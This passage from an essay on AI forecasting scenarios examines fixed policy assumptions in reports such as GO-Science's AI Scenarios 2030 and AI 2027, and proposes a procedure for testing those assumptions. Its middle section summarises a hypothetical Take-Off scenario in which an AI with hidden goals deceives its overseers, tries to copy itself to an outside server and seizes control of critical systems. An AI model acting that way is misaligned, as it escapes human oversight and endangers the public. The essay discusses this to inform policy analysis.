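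Larsen also gives a range for one of the plan's technical assumptions, which is how much the takeoff would slow if the computing power available for research were cut to a tenth. His best guess is that it would be six times slower, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. Across that range, a one-year takeoff would last 3.5 to 8 years. The EU's AI Act took 5.3 years, so a legislature would not have time to pass a similar law in a 3.5-year takeoff but would have more than two years to spare in an 8-year one. Whether a scenario can reasonably hold legislatures fixed therefore depends on an uncertain estimate about computing.

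Larsen suggests varying the published assumptions and also writing scenarios for different plans, including strict American regulation before any international deal, a treaty that limits the number of AI chips, and a single international project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. He says none of these alternatives has a public scenario nearly as detailed as *AI 2040*. Until someone writes scenarios that detailed, readers can't tell whether the plan in *AI 2040* is better than the alternatives or has only had more of its problems found and fixed.

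### Adding a missing response to *AI Scenarios 2030*

In *AI Scenarios 2030*, GO-Science states a large fixed assumption, which is that the UK government makes no policy response. GO-Science left this out so that government departments can add their own policies and see how they perform. Other governments do respond. In the most extreme scenario, the leading American companies merge into a public-private partnership and China nationalises its AI sector.

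For its first set of scenarios, GO-Science chose five uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It cut these to 13 by removing the incoherent ones, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 set has six uncertainties, because GO-Science separated the effect of AI on jobs from how widely people use it. It scores each from 1 to 5. There are 15,625 possible sets of scores, of which it developed five:

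| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high distribution score means many companies and countries compete at the frontier. A low security score means AI systems often evade control and people often misuse them.

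In Take-Off, the leading AI systems outperform experts at almost every cognitive task from 2029. The best one has picked up hidden goals during training, and a leaked memo suggests it tried to copy itself to an outside server. The people in charge dismiss such concerns because they are in an arms race and the system deceives them. It gains significant control over critical systems. The humans who are supposed to approve its decisions almost always do, often without fully understanding them. GO-Science's outlook to 2040 includes attacks on infrastructure, harmful uses of science and, in the worst case, a threat to humanity's existence.

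Now add a British response. Suppose that Parliament passes an emergency law within weeks of the leak. Power companies, hospitals and payment networks may use the leading AI systems only if they can keep running without them, and their staff must practise doing so twice a year. The effects on each part of the scenario might be as follows:

| Uncertainty | Likely change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | None | Companies in America and China build the leading systems |
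| Distribution | None, or less access for Britain | The American partnership decides who may use them |
| Security | Better in Britain, little change elsewhere | The AI keeps its hidden goals, but British services depend on it less |
| Adoption | Slower in Britain | Operators have to prepare a fallback first |
| Job displacement | Slightly lower in Britain | Services keep people who can run them by hand |
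| Global cooperation | None at first | The arms race continues |

The first later step that changes is the AI's control over critical systems, which becomes weaker in Britain. Staff who practise working without the AI can also more easily reject its recommendations, so they approve fewer automatically. If the AI later tries to disrupt the power grid, British hospitals are more likely to stay open.

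The response also slows AI adoption by British companies while their foreign competitors grow quickly, so ministers come under pressure to weaken the law. Take-Off also contains mass protests against AI, which could help keep the law in place. Whether ministers weaken the law might depend on the date of the next general election.

The law hardly affects the chance of takeover, because the AI still has its hidden goals, still controls systems in other countries, and would not need the British grid to release a pathogen. Leaving out British policy therefore matters when asking whether British services survive an attack, but not when asking whether the AI escapes human control.

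A British response could do more if it changed an American decision. If the UK's AI Security Institute, which worked on the scenarios with GO-Science, confirmed that the memo is accurate and persuaded Washington to suspend the system, almost every later step would change. The AI wouldn't gain control of critical systems, but China might take the lead, possibly with an AI that is no safer. GO-Science describes this kind of reaction in Augmented Growth, where dangerous incidents lead to better safety methods and to shared standards among allies. Readers can take a response from one scenario and try it in another.

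GO-Science also advises policymakers to test a plan against all five scenarios. The fallback law would do little good in Slow Burn, where defences generally keep up with attackers and AI has limited autonomy. It might be most useful in Open Frontier, where hostile groups launch frequent cyberattacks and AI systems occasionally escape their operators' control. A department could therefore have good reason to adopt the law even if it thought Take-Off unlikely.

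In Transformation Economy, British policy has a much more direct effect on the outcome. Only half of the people AI replaces find new work, and lower consumer spending almost cancels the economic benefits of AI. If the government replaced part of these workers' lost wages, they would spend more and fewer businesses would lose customers. But much of the profit from AI flows abroad and income tax revenue falls, so the government would have to raise the money some other way. A forecast of British unemployment based on the scenario would probably be too pessimistic if it didn't allow for any such policy.

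The same caution applies to the report's finding that AI could cause serious and possibly existential harm "without government intervention". Dropping those last three words turns a conditional statement into a forecast. GO-Science also states its assumption that more capable AI generally leads to wider use. Readers could vary this assumption in the same way. GO-Science acknowledges that law, culture or limited access might keep use low even if AI became very capable.

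### Grading a scenario afterwards

*AI 2027* is specific enough for its authors to check it against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of each measurable trend with the scenario's. Overall, progress ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By July 2026, a preliminary analysis of newer data put it at about 75 per cent.

The individual results varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, the authors had expected the best score to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75 per cent even in February, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider that a worse measure.

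If AI progress is slower than a scenario assumes, holding some background conditions fixed becomes harder to defend. In *AI 2027*, the takeoff spans 2027. At 75 per cent of that pace, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028, and at 65 per cent, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Both periods include the US presidential election of November 2028. Institutions that follow a set schedule would also have between a third and a half more time to respond at each stage.

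Lifland and Kokotajlo graded some of the social background as well as the technology. The main numerical results in their February assessment cover AI's abilities, computing power and company finances, but they also compared the scenario's descriptions with events and found most on pace. For example, they found that AI personal assistants had struggled to attract many users in 2025, as the scenario predicted. The AI Futures Project's mid-2026 update also checked the predictions about Chinese policy and public attention to AI.

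This kind of grading can't cover a silent assumption, because there is no sentence to compare with events. *AI 2027* assumes without saying so that Congress won't pass a major AI law in early 2027, so graders will have no prediction to mark right or wrong, whatever Congress does.

Writers could test a fixed assumption by publishing a forecast that it will hold. For example, they might give a 90 per cent chance that, before October 2027, Congress will not restrict the use of AI inside the companies that build it. A common way to score such a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the statement proves true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 90 per cent forecast would score 0.01 if Congress passes no such restriction and 0.81 if it does. With enough of these forecasts, readers could see whether a team tends to underestimate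 how much society changes.

### A short procedure

A writer with a finished draft could combine these methods in six steps:

1. Write down the outcome and the few events without which it would not happen.
2. For each event, list everyone who could have prevented, delayed or hastened it. Include governments, rivals, workers, courts and the public even if the draft never mentions them. Ask several people to make their lists separately.
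3. Divide the time each of them has by the time they need to respond. If the result is far below 1, leave that background fixed and say why.
4. Change each of the others in turn and rewrite the story from that point, in a page or less. If the outcome or the advice changes, the assumption is load-bearing.
5. Write at least one version in which several backgrounds change together for the same reason, such as a frightening accident.
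6. Publish the load-bearing assumptions with a probability and a signpost for each, and grade them later.

The table applies this to the backgrounds that matter most in the published scenarios.

| Background | Common fixed assumption | What would show it failing | Variant to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Legislatures and courts neither restrain nor help the leading developer in time | A law or ruling that controls AI models before their release | A regulator gains power over internal models a year before the takeoff, then loses its staff |
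| Rivals and defenders | Nobody outside the leading project can resist its AI | Several developers stay within three months of the frontier as progress speeds up | An independent company spends two years securing hospitals and power grids |
| Economy | Few people lose their jobs before the decisive choices about AI | Unemployment rises by several points in a year and voters blame AI | Office jobs disappear two years before AI automates its own research |
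| Law of persons, property and contract | AI systems own nothing and act through companies | A country lets AI systems own property, or bans companies that AI controls | A moderately capable AI can earn money and keep it for several years before superintelligence |
| Human thought and reaction | Officials judge as well as they did in 2025, and the public stays passive | Reviewers miss more planted flaws when they work without AI, or a large movement wins limits on AI | Officials can no longer assess an AI without its help, and mass protests begin before they vote |

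Ten narrower backgrounds with three states each have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, which is too many to test. Changing one background at a time requires only 20 variants, and fewer once the writer sets aside those with no time to respond. These 20 would miss any two changes that matter only together. Covering every pair would add 180 variants, so the writer has to guess which pairs are likely to share a cause.

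A story that branches every few pages is hard to follow, and readers may remember only the most dramatic ending. CFG dealt with this by stopping at ten scenarios and giving several of them the same text up to the event that separates them. A writer could also publish one full story and put the variants in an appendix, but many readers would then see only the main story, which holds most of the world fixed.
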